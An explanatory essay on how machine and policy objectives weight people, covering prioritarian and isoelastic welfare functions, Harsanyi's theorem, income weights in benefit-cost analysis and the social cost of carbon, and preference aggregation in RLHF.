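# Weighting the worse-off more heavily in machine objectives: prioritarianism, equity weights and equal consideration

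## How an objective can count people unequally

Automated systems help to decide which patients get extra care, which households get cash and whose preferences shape a chatbot's answers. Engineers build or train such a system to maximize or minimize some quantity, called its objective. When the system's choices affect more than one person, the objective has to combine the effects on all of them into a single number, which requires some rate for weighing a benefit to one person against a benefit to another. Ethicists and welfare economists have long disagreed about what that rate should be. Some hold that equal benefits count equally, whoever receives them. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more, morally, the worse off its recipient is. Others put the worst-off person first, give extra weight to certain groups, or require equal results between groups.

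Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, write the general problem as choosing the available option with the highest W(u). Here u lists how well each person does, and W, the social welfare function, turns that list into one score. In their medical triage example, a hospital with a fixed budget must choose whom to treat. Treating patient i costs cᵢ and adds bᵢ quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health or its equivalent) to the aᵢ the patient would have without treatment.

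If W is the plain sum of QALYs, the aᵢ don't affect the choice, because they are included in the total whoever gets treated. Two patients who would each gain four QALYs at the same cost tie, even if one would live one more year without treatment and the other thirty. For that difference to matter, W has to depend on people's levels (how well off they are before the benefit) as well as their gains.

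### Weights that nobody chose

The most common social welfare function is a weighted sum:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Each w is a weight, the factor that multiplies each unit of benefit to that person. Leaving the weights out of the formula is the same as setting them all to 1, which is one of many possible answers to the question of how much each person counts.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, apply this to predictive accuracy, the most ordinary objective in their field. A classifier that maximises the share of correct predictions also maximises a welfare function that weights everyone equally and gives each person 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A model of limited capacity cannot be right about everyone, so they treat accuracy as a scarce good that training distributes. They give the example of a school that trains a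 model to predict which students will pass an exit exam if they get extra help. Maximising accuracy then means maximising the number of successes, regardless of who the successful students are or how much each of them gains by passing.

If an objective weights every person equally, a group that makes up 5% of the data gets 5% of the weight in the average, so a model can do badly on that group and still score well. A designer could weight groups equally instead. *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* (2026), which deals with choosing one shared set of input variables for several populations, averages over populations in most of its experiments and by default gives each the same weight. If each population's score is an average over its members, a person in a small population then counts for more than a person in a large one.

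The unit of measurement can also act as a weight, since doubling the number that stands for someone's benefit has the same effect as doubling their weight. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) documents a case that affected millions of patients. Health systems in the United States used a commercial algorithm to identify patients with complex needs for additional help, and it predicted the cost of their care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Unequal access to care made cost an unreliable measure of illness. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, so the objective in effect counted their illness for less, even though nobody had to specify a racial weight. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5.

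Something similar can happen when developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards responses that people prefer. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developer pools their choices. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that this pooling largely avoids the question of how to combine conflicting preferences, and they cite several earlier studies in which RLHF gives less weight to minority groups. In their model, each person's preferences are a list of numbers, one for each feature of a response, and the system aims at an explicitly weighted average of the lists. Even with equal weights, a person whose list contains larger numbers pulls the average further, so the result also depends on the scale on which the developer records preferences.

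Analysts can also infer the weights from an allocation. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) shows how to do this for classifiers by assuming that a model's decisions maximise a weighted sum and solving for the weights. Each person's weight is then inversely proportional to their marginal gain from receiving the benefit. The inferred weights can differ from a policy's apparent priorities. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) applied a related method to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that prioritised indigenous households. Those households also benefited more than others, and after accounting for that, the researchers found that the programme had in effect given them a lower weight. Weights inferred this way describe a pattern of decisions and are not evidence of anyone's intention. Any error in the estimates of how much each person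 gains also carries over into the weights.

### Income, priority and category weights

People who propose to weight the worse-off more heavily may mean any of three things, each with its own formula and justification.

Income weights adjust the dollar values used in benefit-cost analysis, the standard method for appraising public policy. The analysis adds up what people would pay for their gains and subtracts what others would accept for their losses. A dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so the same improvement in someone's life is worth fewer dollars when that person is poor. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, imagine a policy worth $100 to a corporate attorney that costs a custodial worker $90. Without weights, the policy passes by $10. An income weight multiplies each person's dollars by the value of an extra dollar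 at that person's income. Equitable Growth (2025) describes the usual method, in which the weight at income y is proportional to y^(−η). The parameter η, the income elasticity, sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If the attorney earns five times as much as the custodian and η = 1, the custodian's dollars get five times the weight, and the $90 loss counts as $450 against the attorney's $100 gain. The policy then fails, and at this income ratio it would fail even with η as low as 0.1.

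The income weight converts dollars into well-being, and a unit of well-being then counts the same for the custodian as for the attorney.

A priority weight applies after that conversion. It depends only on a person's level of well-being and rises as that level falls. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, illustrate it with two people, Andre and Beatrice, where Andre is worse off. Adding the same increment of well-being to either person gives the same total. Prioritarians first apply a function g to each person's well-being, which always rises with well-being but more slowly at higher levels, and then add up the results. By this measure, the increment does more good if it goes to Andre. The dispute over whether this is right is about ethics, not the usefulness of money.

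For a policy measured in dollars, the two weights multiply. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, derives the combined weight on a small change in someone's income as g′(u) × u′(y), where g′(u) is the slope of g at the person's level of well-being and u′(y) is the well-being that an extra dollar brings. A utilitarian adds up well-being unaltered, so g′ is constant and only the income weight remains. Suppose that the attorney's well-being is 1.5 times the custodian's and that the priority weight is inversely proportional to well-being. The custodian's dollars then get 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 times the weight of the attorney's. The 7.5 alone doesn't show how much of the difference comes from a claim about the well-being a dollar brings and how much from a moral judgement.

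Inconsistent terms add to the confusion between the two rationales. *Benefit–cost analysis and distributional weights* uses "distributional weights" for both the utilitarian version and the version with extra inequality aversion. Acland and Greenberg call the income weight a "utility-weight" and reserve "equity-weight" for additional concern about the welfare of the disadvantaged. Climate economists, however, usually say "equity weight" to mean an income weight. Acland and Greenberg show that economists have conflated the two rationales, in some cases throughout whole articles on the subject.

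A category weight applies to everyone in a class, such as patients in a severity band, residents of a deprived area or members of a protected group. Hammitt lists health, age, gender, race, ethnicity, region and historical disadvantage among the characteristics that could in principle determine weights. Because membership decides the weight, a prosperous resident of a deprived area gets the full extra weight and a destitute person across the boundary gets none. The case for categories is often practical, because an institution may know where someone lives without knowing how well off that person is. Categories can also reflect claims that levels do not capture, such as a claim to redress for past treatment.

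Recent machine-learning work combines category and priority weights in one objective. In *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization*, a set of category weights ρ fixes the relative importance of each population, and a separate parameter α controls how strongly the objective favours populations that are doing badly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to spend a limited budget for collecting people's preferences. Maximising the average can leave some subgroups below a minimum acceptable level even when the budget would suffice for all of them. The paper proves that, in that situation, some choice of category weights makes at least one optimal allocation meet every minimum. It also proves that when the parameter favouring low scorers becomes extreme enough, the objective selects the allocation that makes the lowest score as high as possible, with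 or without category weights.

### The isoelastic function

Priority weights need a definite g, and the usual choice is the isoelastic function, which economists also name after Anthony Atkinson:

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or W = Σ log uᵢ when ε = 1

The parameter ε sets the degree of inequality aversion. A small gain to a person at level u raises W in proportion to u^(−ε), the priority weight. With ε = 0, the weight is 1 at every level and W is the plain sum. Halving a person's level doubles their weight when ε = 1 and quadruples it when ε = 2. As ε grows without limit, the function approaches maximin, the rule that picks the option in which the worst-off person does best.

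Chen and Hooker, who call the function "alpha fairness", give the exchange rate it implies: a loss of (uⱼ/uᵢ)^ε units for a person at the higher level uⱼ cancels out a one-unit gain for a person at the lower level uᵢ. For levels of 20 and 4, the rate is about 2.2 when ε = 0.5, 5 when ε = 1, and 25 when ε = 2. They add that ε has no apparent meaning apart from setting this rate, which makes it hard to choose a value for a given application.

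Much of the machine-learning literature uses a close relative, the weighted power mean, which Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, defines as

M = (Σ wᵢuᵢ^p)^(1/p)

With equal weights and p = 1 − ε, it ranks options exactly as the isoelastic function does. So p falls as ε rises, and a plain average has ε = 0 and p = 1. The letter α can refer to either parameter, since it corresponds to ε in alpha fairness and to p in the feature-selection work.

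### Two people and three options

Suppose there are two people, A and B, and three options. The first option leaves A at 6 and B at 16, written (6, 16). The second leaves them at (4, 20), and the third at (5, 12). The numbers are levels of well-being, so any conversion from money has already been made.

| Rule | (6, 16) | (4, 20) | (5, 12) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (ε = 0) | 22 | 24 | 17 | (4, 20) |
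| Isoelastic, ε = 0.5 | 12.90 | 12.94 | 11.40 | (4, 20) |
| Isoelastic, ε = 1 | 4.56 | 4.38 | 4.09 | (6, 16) |
| Maximin (lowest level) | 6 | 4 | 5 | (6, 16) |
| Smallest gap | 10 | 16 | 7 | (5, 12) |

Moving from (4, 20) to (6, 16) gives A two units and takes four from B. This is an improvement only if a unit to A is worth more than two units to B, on average over the change in each one's amount. With ε = 0.5, a unit to A is worth about 1.9 times as much as a unit to B, so (4, 20) is still narrowly better. With ε = 1, it is worth about 3.6 times as much, so (6, 16) is better. The choice switches near ε = 0.54, so a mild priority for the worse-off can leave the same outcome best as under a plain sum.

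The scores in different rows are in different units, and the power mean converts them back to the scale of well-being. With ε = 1, (6, 16) is as good as both people having a well-being of 9.80, and (4, 20) is as good as both having 8.94.

The result also depends on where the scale has its zero. Adding 10 to every level turns the two leading options into (16, 26) and (14, 30). Every gain, loss and gap stays the same, and the plain sum still ranks (14, 30) higher. But ε = 1 now ranks it higher too, because the ratio between the two people's levels has shrunk. This illustrates a general point in Hammitt, that a utilitarian needs only to compare differences in well-being between people, while a prioritarian must be able to compare their levels too. A designer who applies the isoelastic function to some convenient score, such as a satisfaction rating, has to be able to defend the zero of that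 score.

Even with high inequality aversion, the function can accept wide gaps between people. With ε = 1, (1, 100) scores the same as (10, 10), and with ε = 2, so does (5.5, 55). Chen and Hooker regard this as an anomaly, since for any ε of 1 or more the function can rank perfect equality no higher than an arbitrarily wide spread. It looks less odd if the aim is to give weight to low levels, because the gap between two people then doesn't matter in itself. With ε = 2, if A falls from 10 to 5, no gain to B can make the result as good as (10, 10).

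### Conditions on a fair objective

Economists judge such rules by general conditions, three of which recur throughout the literature. Under anonymity, swapping two people's positions leaves the value of an outcome unchanged. Under the Pareto principle, one outcome is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Under the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one makes the outcome better (or, in a weaker form, no worse), provided that nothing is lost in the transfer and the two people's order isn't reversed.

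The isoelastic function with equal weights satisfies all three whenever ε is above 0. The plain sum satisfies only the weaker form of Pigou-Dalton, because a transfer that wastes nothing leaves the total unchanged.

Minimising the gap fails the Pareto principle because it selects (5, 12), where A and B are both worse off than at (6, 16). This is called levelling down. Dividing the gap by the average level, as one common inequality measure does, leads to the same choice. No set of positive weights could favour (5, 12) over (6, 16), so an objective that selects (5, 12) does something other than weight people's benefits.

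None of the three conditions determines whether (4, 20) or (6, 16) is better. Transferring two units from B to A without waste would turn (4, 20) into (6, 18), which is an improvement under Pigou-Dalton. But (6, 16) has two fewer units in total, and the principle doesn't cover transfers that lose units. Cousins reports that Pigou-Dalton, together with a set of axioms due to Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman, narrows the choice to rules that rank outcomes the same way as a sum of powers or of logarithms. That is a strong reason to use this family of functions, but it doesn't fix the exponent, which determines how much loss is acceptable.

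Category weights fail anonymity, because the ranking of options can change when two people trade places. Suppose A belongs to a favoured class and gets weight 3 against B's 1, with no priority weight. With A's level listed first, the weighted totals are 34 for (6, 16) and 32 for (4, 20), so the rule picks the option that is better for A, who is worse off. If A and B trade places, the options become (16, 6) and (20, 4), with totals of 54 and 64, and the same weights pick the option that leaves B at 4. A priority weight would now give the extra weight to B, because B is worse off, but the category weight still gives it to A. This is a fault if class membership was meant as a proxy for being badly off, and the intended result if the class has a claim of its own.

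Anonymity is close to equal consideration, a moral idea that nearly all sides accept. Equal consideration means that no one's interests should count for less because of whose they are. A priority weight satisfies anonymity, since anyone at level 4 would get the same weight. Philosophers still disagree over whether that is enough for equal consideration, because a unit of benefit to B counts for less than a unit to A while B is better off.

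## Counting equal benefits equally, and what that implies for money

Utilitarians hold that equal consideration requires adding up everyone's benefits with a weight of 1 for each person. Jeremy Bentham made this doctrine widely known at the end of the eighteenth century, and John Stuart Mill later credited him with the dictum that everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one. On this view rank doesn't matter, so a duke's toothache counts as much as an equally bad toothache in his cook.

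Peter Singer restated the idea in *Practical Ethics* (1979) as a principle of giving equal weight to the like interests of everyone an action affects. Equal weight can lead to unequal shares. Singer imagines someone with two doses of morphine who comes upon two earthquake victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and the other in slight pain from a gashed thigh. Both doses should go to the first victim, because even the second dose relieves more pain there. The worse-off victim gets both only because she gains more from each dose. If the morphine did more for the other victim, it would go to him under the same principle.

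Impartiality alone doesn't show that we should add up benefits. Maximin is also impartial, since it ignores who the worst-off person is, but it ranks outcomes without adding up benefits. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for summing in 1955.

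### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem is about prospects, meaning options that give chances of various outcomes, and it has three premises.

The first is that what is good for each person obeys expected utility theory, which rests on four axioms. Any two prospects can be compared. The ranking of prospects is transitive. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change which of the two is better. No outcome is so extreme that a small enough chance of it could never be outweighed. If a ranking satisfies all four, an analyst can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the value of a prospect is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

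The second premise is that the moral ranking of prospects, which takes everyone into account, obeys the same axioms. The third, called ex ante Pareto, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the sum by dividing fruit between Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. In their example, a banana has a utility of 1 for each of them and a coconut has a utility of 0. An apple is as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, so its utility for her is 0.6. A strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Bob. Giving each of them a banana has a moral value of 1, and giving each a coconut has a moral value of 0. The task is to find the moral value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

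Suppose Ann and Bob could face either of two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of the apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of the strawberry or a coconut. Neither toss is better for either person, so by ex ante Pareto the two are equally good.

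By the second premise, the value of each toss is the average of its two outcomes. Two coconuts are worth 0, so the value of apple-and-strawberry must equal the value of apple-and-coconut plus the value of coconut-and-strawberry. Each of those outcomes improves on two coconuts for one person only. While Bob has a coconut regardless, an apple for Ann is as good as a 60% chance of a banana for her, so it is worth 0.6 times the moral value of giving a banana to Ann alone. Call that value w_A, and call the matching value for Bob w_B. Then

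value of apple and strawberry = 0.6 w_A + 0.5 w_B

This is a weighted sum, and the same steps work for other outcomes and larger groups. The additive form comes from the arithmetic of probability, because under the premises, getting two benefits together is equivalent to getting them separately with the same chances.

The premises allow unequal weights. Ex ante Pareto makes both weights positive, and the two-banana case shows that they add up to 1, but weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would satisfy every premise. Equal weights require a further symmetry condition, close to the anonymity condition above, under which swapping Ann and Bob makes no moral difference.

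Symmetry requires a common unit of well-being. If having a banana instead of a coconut does three times as much good for Ann as for Bob, then equal weight per unit of well-being means w_A = 0.75 and w_B = 0.25 on the scales used here. We can't infer that factor of three from their attitudes to gambles, because each person's scale has an arbitrary unit, so the comparison between them must come from another source.

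The axioms of Debreu and Gorman allow a sum of powers or logarithms of people's levels and do not fix the exponent. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) compares Harsanyi's theorem with theorems of this kind, in which an increasing function transforms each person's value before the values are added. If the individual and moral values both come from expected utility theory, that function must be linear, so low utilities cannot get extra weight.

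### What critics reject

Someone who cares about inequality may deny that the two coin tosses are equally good. The first leaves Ann and Bob both lucky or both unlucky, while the second always leaves one of them with a coconut and the other with something better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept the Pareto principle for known outcomes but reject it for prospects. Many prioritarians avoid the theorem's conclusion in the same way. Others reject the axiom about mixing in a third prospect.

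Amartya Sen granted the premises but questioned what the conclusion means. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount, he thought Harsanyi's theorems had hardly any relevance to social ethics. Harsanyi's utilities represent a ranking of gambles and may not be amounts of well-being. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, then the sum of utilities is a sum of square roots of well-being. This is the isoelastic rule with ε = 0.5, so the theorem would support giving priority to the worse-off.

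So the result is utilitarian only if the risks worth taking for a person's own sake show how much good each outcome does that person. This is a large assumption, but it has some plausibility. If a 50% chance of a banana and a 50% chance of a coconut are together exactly as good for Bob as a certain strawberry, it is natural to say that the strawberry is halfway between the coconut and the banana for him, and it isn't obvious what other evidence could show that it is closer to the banana.

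### The theorem in work on RLHF

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human goals and values, use the theorem to decide what a system with many users should maximise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes their argument that, if the theorem's premises hold, the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the utility functions of the people it serves. It adds that the theorem requires everyone to have the same beliefs about probabilities, which is not true of a large population of users.

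In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use the theorem to justify adding up users' utilities in RLHF, so that the reward for a response should be its average utility across the population. They note in a footnote that their utilities describe fixed outcomes, whereas the theorem's describe gambles. This difference matters because the size of a user's utility in their model comes from how consistently the user picks one response over another, and the theorem gives no reason to add numbers of that kind.

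Their main finding is that standard RLHF doesn't compute the average anyway, because it fits a single utility function to everyone's choices. In their example, 70% of users prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of utility, and 30% prefer B by 10 units. The average utility of A relative to B is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so B is better. But in their model of how people choose, the first group picks A about 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins about 51% of all comparisons and the trained model favours A. Increasing the second group's preference for B from 10 units to 100 would change almost nothing, because those users already choose B nearly every time. For normally distributed data, they prove that the method weights users by the variance of their choices, which gives the least weight to people with the firmest preferences.

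They propose a different training loss, which counts only how often the learned ranking agrees with the recorded choices. In simulations with digital twins (simulated users calibrated to real people), it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The mathematical guarantee requires individual utilities to be spread symmetrically around their average. The 70%/30% example doesn't meet this condition, and because A wins a majority of comparisons there, the new method would also choose A. The paper cites an earlier proof that no method can recover average utility from such comparisons in every case. Developers who accept Harsanyi's argument therefore still need a way to measure how much people care. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that even someone who accepts the utilitarian ideal may often do better in practice with a rule that isn't utilitarian.

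### From well-being to dollars

Whatever the merits of the theorem, an objective that counts well-being equally can't also count dollars equally if an extra dollar does more for a poor person. The size of the correction follows from a formula for how income affects well-being. Economists usually take

u(y) = y^(1−η) / (1−η), or log y when η = 1

where y is income and η is the income elasticity. The slope of this function is y^(−η), so a small gain of d dollars raises the well-being of a person with income y by d × y^(−η). The same gain raises the well-being of a reference person, whose income is y_ref, by d × y_ref^(−η). Dividing the first by the second gives

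income weight = (y_ref / y)^η

A person's weight is the number of dollars the reference person would have to receive to benefit as much as that person would from one dollar.

| Income relative to the reference | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Half | 2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4 |
| One third | 3 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 9 |
| One tenth | 10 | 25 | 32 | 100 |

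With η = 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with $50,000 as to someone with $100,000, and equal percentage losses do equal harm. With η = 1.5 and a tenfold gap in income, a dollar is worth about 32 times as much to the poorer person.

This is the isoelastic function again, with η in place of ε, but economists can estimate η from choices about insurance and saving because it describes how people benefit from money. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, cites a range of 1.2 to 2.0 for η from a recent meta-analysis. The formula assumes that people with the same income get the same benefit from an extra dollar, and it is accurate only for small changes in income. If a policy would take half of someone's income, the analyst has to compare u before and after.

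Acland warns against calculating the weights from income before taxes and benefits, which makes the weights on poor households too high, and against ignoring household size, since the same income provides less per person in a larger family. Analysts often know only how many people fall into each income band. Using the weight at the middle of the band then understates the average weight, because weights rise faster below the middle than they fall above it. With η = 1.4, a reference income of $80,000 and incomes spread evenly between $20,000 and $60,000, the weight at the midpoint is 2.6 and the average is 3.1.

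### Weighting the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of CO2. If it is $190, a measure that avoids a tonne for less than $190 passes a benefit-cost test. Much of the damage will fall on people far poorer than those whose governments calculate it, so income weights can change the figure substantially.

Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) measured the change with GIVE, one of three models behind the $190 estimate that the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2023. They gave each country a single weight based on its income relative to the United States, with η = 1.4. The weighted social cost of carbon ranged from $400 to more than $1,300 per tonne. The lower figure comes from discounting future well-being by 1.5% a year simply because it is in the future, and the higher one from discounting it by 0.1%.

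The difference between $1,300 and $190 reflects both the weights and different discounting. To separate the two, the researchers ran the model with and without weights, keeping everything else the same, and found that the weights raised the result by a factor of nearly eight. This factor was almost the same at every rate of time preference they tried, but it depended heavily on η. It was roughly four to ten for values of η between 1 and 1.5, and more than 25 for η = 2. The factors are so large because median income in the United States is above roughly the 90th percentile of incomes worldwide, so nearly everyone else gets a weight above 1. Country-level weights also leave out inequality within countries, and the researchers expect that including it would raise the figure further.

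Raising η can lower the social cost of carbon, because η also affects discounting. In the Ramsey formula, the discount rate on future dollars is ρ + ηg, where ρ is the rate of pure time preference and g is the growth rate of income. If future people will be richer than people today, a higher η gives their losses less weight. As η rises from zero, the equity-weighted social cost of carbon falls at first because this effect dominates, then rises as the extra weight on poor countries becomes the larger effect.

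This double role is one of the better arguments for income weights. An analyst who discounts future damage because future people will be richer has already accepted that a dollar matters less to the rich. If the analyst then leaves out income weights, they apply that principle between a Kenyan today and a richer Kenyan in 2100, but not between a Kenyan and an American today. That difference could perhaps be justified, but the analyst has to give a reason for it.

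Using unweighted dollars can also give a rich person's death more weight than a poor person's, because economists often value a reduction in the risk of death at what people would pay for it, and rich people can pay more. *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026) cites a 2025 calculation by Bressler in which one death in Ireland counts as much as 76 deaths in Niger. In that calculation, valuing every life at the global average raised the social cost of carbon from $237 to $380.

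### The choice of reference income

A weighted figure expresses damage in terms of what a dollar is worth to a person with the reference income, so changing the reference changes the figure even when the damage stays the same. Suppose the weighted social cost of carbon is $1,300 with American income as the reference. Switching to a country with a third of that income divides every weight by 4.7, and the figure falls to about $280.

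Whether a policy is worthwhile doesn't change either, provided that the costs are weighted too. If avoiding the tonne costs Americans $300, the benefit on the American scale is $1,300 and the cost is $300. On the other scale, an American's dollar has a weight of about 0.21, so the cost becomes about $64, and the benefit is still a little over four times the cost. It would be a mistake to reject the policy by comparing the weighted $280 benefit with the unweighted $300 cost. Prest and colleagues liken the reference income to a choice of unit. A headline figure of $1,300 is also misleading when poor people would pay for the emission cuts, because the dollars they pay need weights above 1 too.

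### Negishi weights

Many climate models do the opposite of income weighting. They divide the world into regions and maximise a weighted sum of well-being, using weights named after Takashi Negishi. Each region's Negishi weight is inversely proportional to how much well-being an extra dollar adds there, which makes it proportional to y^η. Multiplying this weight by the value of an extra dollar, y^(−η), gives the same result for every region, so an extra dollar counts the same everywhere. As a result, a unit of well-being counts for more in richer regions. With η = 1.5 and a tenfold income gap, it gets about 32 times the weight in the richer region.

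*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) explains why modellers adopted these weights. Negishi proved in 1960 that maximising a sum with suitable weights finds the outcome that competitive markets would reach, which is convenient for computation. William Nordhaus and Zili Yang, who built the widely used RICE model, also wanted to keep the model from recommending large transfers between regions, which they thought politically unrealistic, and to have a single worldwide carbon price, which cuts emissions at the lowest cost in dollars.

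These aims are reasonable for a model that predicts what markets would do, but they don't justify calling the result the best policy. Critics whom Lang quotes object that such models work "as if human welfare is more valuable in the richer parts of the world". The weights also suppress the lower value of extra money to richer people in comparisons between regions, although the same models rely on it in comparisons between generations.

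Lang reran RICE with equal weights on everyone's well-being and no transfers between regions. With a single global carbon price, the best price in 2025 was about 15% higher than under Negishi weights. When prices could differ by region, rich regions paid more and poor regions less, and total emissions were 21% lower. Africa had the most influence on the uniform price because it faces the highest damage from an extra tonne and has the fastest population growth. Lang also proves that the effect could reverse if climate change would harm poor countries little and cutting emissions would cost them a lot.

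An increase of 15% looks small next to an eightfold one. The models differ, but a more important reason for the gap is probably that the two figures apply to different decisions. Prest and colleagues express worldwide damage in American dollars, and a dollar adds little to an American's well-being. A worldwide carbon price also imposes costs on poor countries, and weighting well-being equally magnifies those costs along with the damage. The eightfold rise is relevant to a rich country deciding how much of its own money to spend on cutting emissions, but it doesn't mean that everyone should face a carbon price eight times as high.

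### What governments have done

In the United States, Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. The Office of Management and Budget's *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4* (2023) replaced the 2003 version. It allowed but didn't require agencies to use income weights. An agency that used weights had to apply them to all costs and benefits, and could present the weighted result either as its main analysis or alongside a conventional one. The guidance suggested η = 1.4 and median US income as the reference, but Prest and colleagues found little in it to help an agency decide whether to use weights. The $190 social cost of carbon was calculated without income weights.

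The option lasted little more than a year. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, and the Office of Management and Budget rescinded it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 text. In April the office's director also rescinded the companion guidance on federal programmes and restored a version from 1992 (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). While working at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024, Acland took part in the first income-weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

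At about the same time, in January 2025, an executive order directed agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon when they assess regulations (Kemp and Van Doren, 2025, *How Should We Value the Future?*). The official figure had been $42 under President Obama, $7 or less in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden. Kemp and Van Doren attribute much of these changes to discount rates.

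Other governments have gone further. Prest and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that the German government used income weights in its official social cost of carbon, with German income as the reference, and that the United Kingdom allowed weights in benefit-cost analysis generally. Acland describes the British guidance, the Green Book, as following much the same method as the 2023 American text.

Income weighting has become rare in research on the social cost of carbon. Zito Guerriero and colleagues reviewed a database of 515 studies with original estimates of that cost. The share using some form of income weighting fell from almost 40% of studies published between 2000 and 2005 to fewer than 5% of those published between 2020 and 2025. The decline is little evidence about the method's merits, since the review didn't find that anyone had refuted it. Most studies use average consumption, so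 a dollar of damage counts the same wherever it occurs.

### Objections to income weights

The usual defence of unweighted sums is the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, under which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite Sen's reply that if the winners do pay compensation, everyone gains, and the ordinary Pareto principle is enough to approve the policy. If they don't, the possibility of compensation doesn't help the losers.

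A more practical version of the defence says that governments should choose the policies with the largest gains in dollars and help the poor through taxes and benefits. Otherwise, weights can justify projects that are really inefficient transfers. With a reference income of $50,000 and η = 1, a project that costs someone with an income of $100,000 $100 and gives $40 to someone with an income of $25,000 passes, since the weighted benefit is $80 and the weighted cost is $50. But transferring the $100 in cash would give the poorer person far more than $40, even after a generous allowance for the costs of taxation.

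The example is a good argument for the cash transfer if the transfer will actually happen, but it gives no reason to prefer doing nothing over doing the project. *Within-country inequality and the shaping of a just global climate policy* (Young-Brun, Dennig and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this matters for carbon taxes. It models 179 countries, each divided into ten income groups, and compares ways of limiting warming to 2 °C. One scheme charges the same carbon tax everywhere. Another follows the logic of income weights by setting lower taxes in poorer countries, which costs more dollars in total for the same climate result.

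A uniform tax with the revenue shared equally among everyone worldwide did best, raising inequality-adjusted average consumption by up to 15% compared with no new policy. This supports the objection, but the scheme involves international transfers of up to 2.25% of world output. With no transfers between countries, and the tax refunded in a way that left the distribution unchanged, different taxes for rich and poor countries did better than a uniform one. When each country shared its revenue equally among its own residents, the uniform tax was better until the middle of the century. So the case for weights is strongest where redistribution won't happen, which is usual between countries and less common within them.

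A second objection is that governments don't accept such trade-offs anywhere else. With η = 1.4, a dollar is worth 25 times as much to someone with a tenth of the reference income. A rich country that applied this consistently would keep giving money to much poorer countries even if most of it got lost on the way. No country does this, so using the weights for carbon alone looks arbitrary.

Singer and many other utilitarians accept the implication and conclude that rich countries should give far more. How governments behave is evidence of what they are willing to pay, but it doesn't settle how much a dollar benefits a poor person. One could also reply that a country has a stronger duty not to harm others than to help them, so it can weight the harm from its emissions without owing aid on the same terms. That may be right, but utilitarians can't use this reply, because they count only effects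 on well-being. A government also can't avoid the question by leaving weights out. Prest and colleagues point out that ignoring damage abroad gives foreigners a weight of zero, and that past US estimates have either done this or counted foreign damage at face value, a choice that can itself change the social cost of carbon tenfold.

A related worry is that very large weights could let effects on a few very poor people outweigh everything else. Acland and David Greenberg recommended limits, and Acland uses a maximum of 5 and a minimum of 0.2. In the United States, the maximum applies to incomes below about $14,000 and the minimum to incomes above about $140,000, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size. About 85% of households fall in between. Acland calls the limits arbitrary but defends them partly because there is little evidence about the value of a dollar outside that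 range. Limits set for one rich country wouldn't carry over easily to climate policy, though. A maximum of 5 would apply to every country with less than about a third of American income, so a dollar would get the same weight in all of them.

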